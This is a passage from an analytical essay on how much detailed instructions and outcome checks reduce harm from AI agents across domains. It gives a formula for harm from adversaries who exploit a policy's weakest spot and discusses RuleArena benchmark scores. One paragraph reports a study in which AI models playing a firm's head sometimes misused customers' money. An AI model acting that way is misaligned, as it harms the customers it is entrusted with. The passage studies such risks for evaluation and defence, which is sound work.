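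### When one feature offsets another

Getting around the instructions causes less harm when someone checks the outcome before it takes effect. In the earlier example, 5% of requests came from adversaries who exploited the policy's weakest point, where the agent caused harm 60% of the time. They added 3.0 percentage points to the overall rate of harm. If a check stopped 90% of the bad refunds at that point before the shop paid them, the adversaries would add only 0.3 points.

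They would probably move, however. The policy had a second weak spot, where the agent caused harm 40% of the time. If the check didn't cover it, adversaries who found it would add 5% × 40% = 2.0 points. In general, if h_i is the rate of harm on requests of type i and k_i is the share of those harms that the check stops, adversaries who make up a share a of requests add

a · (largest value of h_i · (1 − k_i))

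A check therefore protects against adversaries only as well as it covers their best remaining option. This is why the table rates payment screening below tax calculation, although people gain by evading both. The tax office can compare a salary with the employer's report, whereas a bank may have only seconds to decide whether a customer is sending money to a relative or to a fraudster. A bank that can hold a suspicious payment for a day has a better chance of checking it, but this delays some honest customers.

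Other pairs of features interact too. A domain that changes often can still suit detailed rules if the changes are public and dated, which is why tax receives a medium rating for stability rather than a low one. Long feedback delays matter less in a stable domain, because a correction that arrives after two years is still useful if nothing else has changed. Investment advice changes often and has long feedback delays, so by the time an operator learns that a rule failed, the conditions it was written for may have passed.

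### Whether the model matters more than the domain

A rival view is that harm depends mainly on what the model can do and how it tends to behave, and that the focus on domains is misplaced. On this view, an operator who wants fewer errors should change the model before changing its instructions.

RuleArena contains strong evidence that switching models can improve accuracy more than adding text to the prompt. Given the same luggage rules and no example, five of the six models answered between 1% and 4% of the easy problems correctly, while o1-preview, the only one trained to reason at length before answering, got 54%. Even with an example, none of the other five scored above 32%.

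Models' inclinations vary as widely as their abilities. In *Chat Bankman-Fried* (2024), Biancotti and colleagues had 12 models play the head of a financial firm who could use customers' money to pay the firm's debts. The models differed greatly in how likely they were to do so. Changing the incentives and regulations shifted their choices in the direction economists would expect, but by different amounts. Models given the same instructions also differed in phishing detection and in the tests with faulty code, both described earlier.

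A better model can cause less harm in every domain and still gain more from added detail in some domains than in others. RuleArena's scores let us compare how the model and the domain influence the effect of added detail. Across the six models, the example raised accuracy by an average of 14.5 percentage points on luggage problems and 0.2 points on basketball problems.

In a simple analysis of variance, the domain accounts for about 35% of the variation in how much the example helped, the difficulty of the problem for another 26%, and the model for about 12%. The rest comes from chance and from particular combinations of model and problem. In this test, the domain was a better guide than the model to whether the example would help, even though the model made a very large difference to some of the scores.

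That calculation covers two domains, six models from 2024 and one kind of added text, so other tests could reverse the order. It also doesn't show whether the order comes from the features of the two domains or from how well Zhou and colleagues chose the example for each.

The rival view is likely to become stronger as models improve, at least where the right answer doesn't depend on the operator's choices. A model that makes no arithmetic errors still needs an airline's current prices, but not a worked example of how to calculate a luggage fee.
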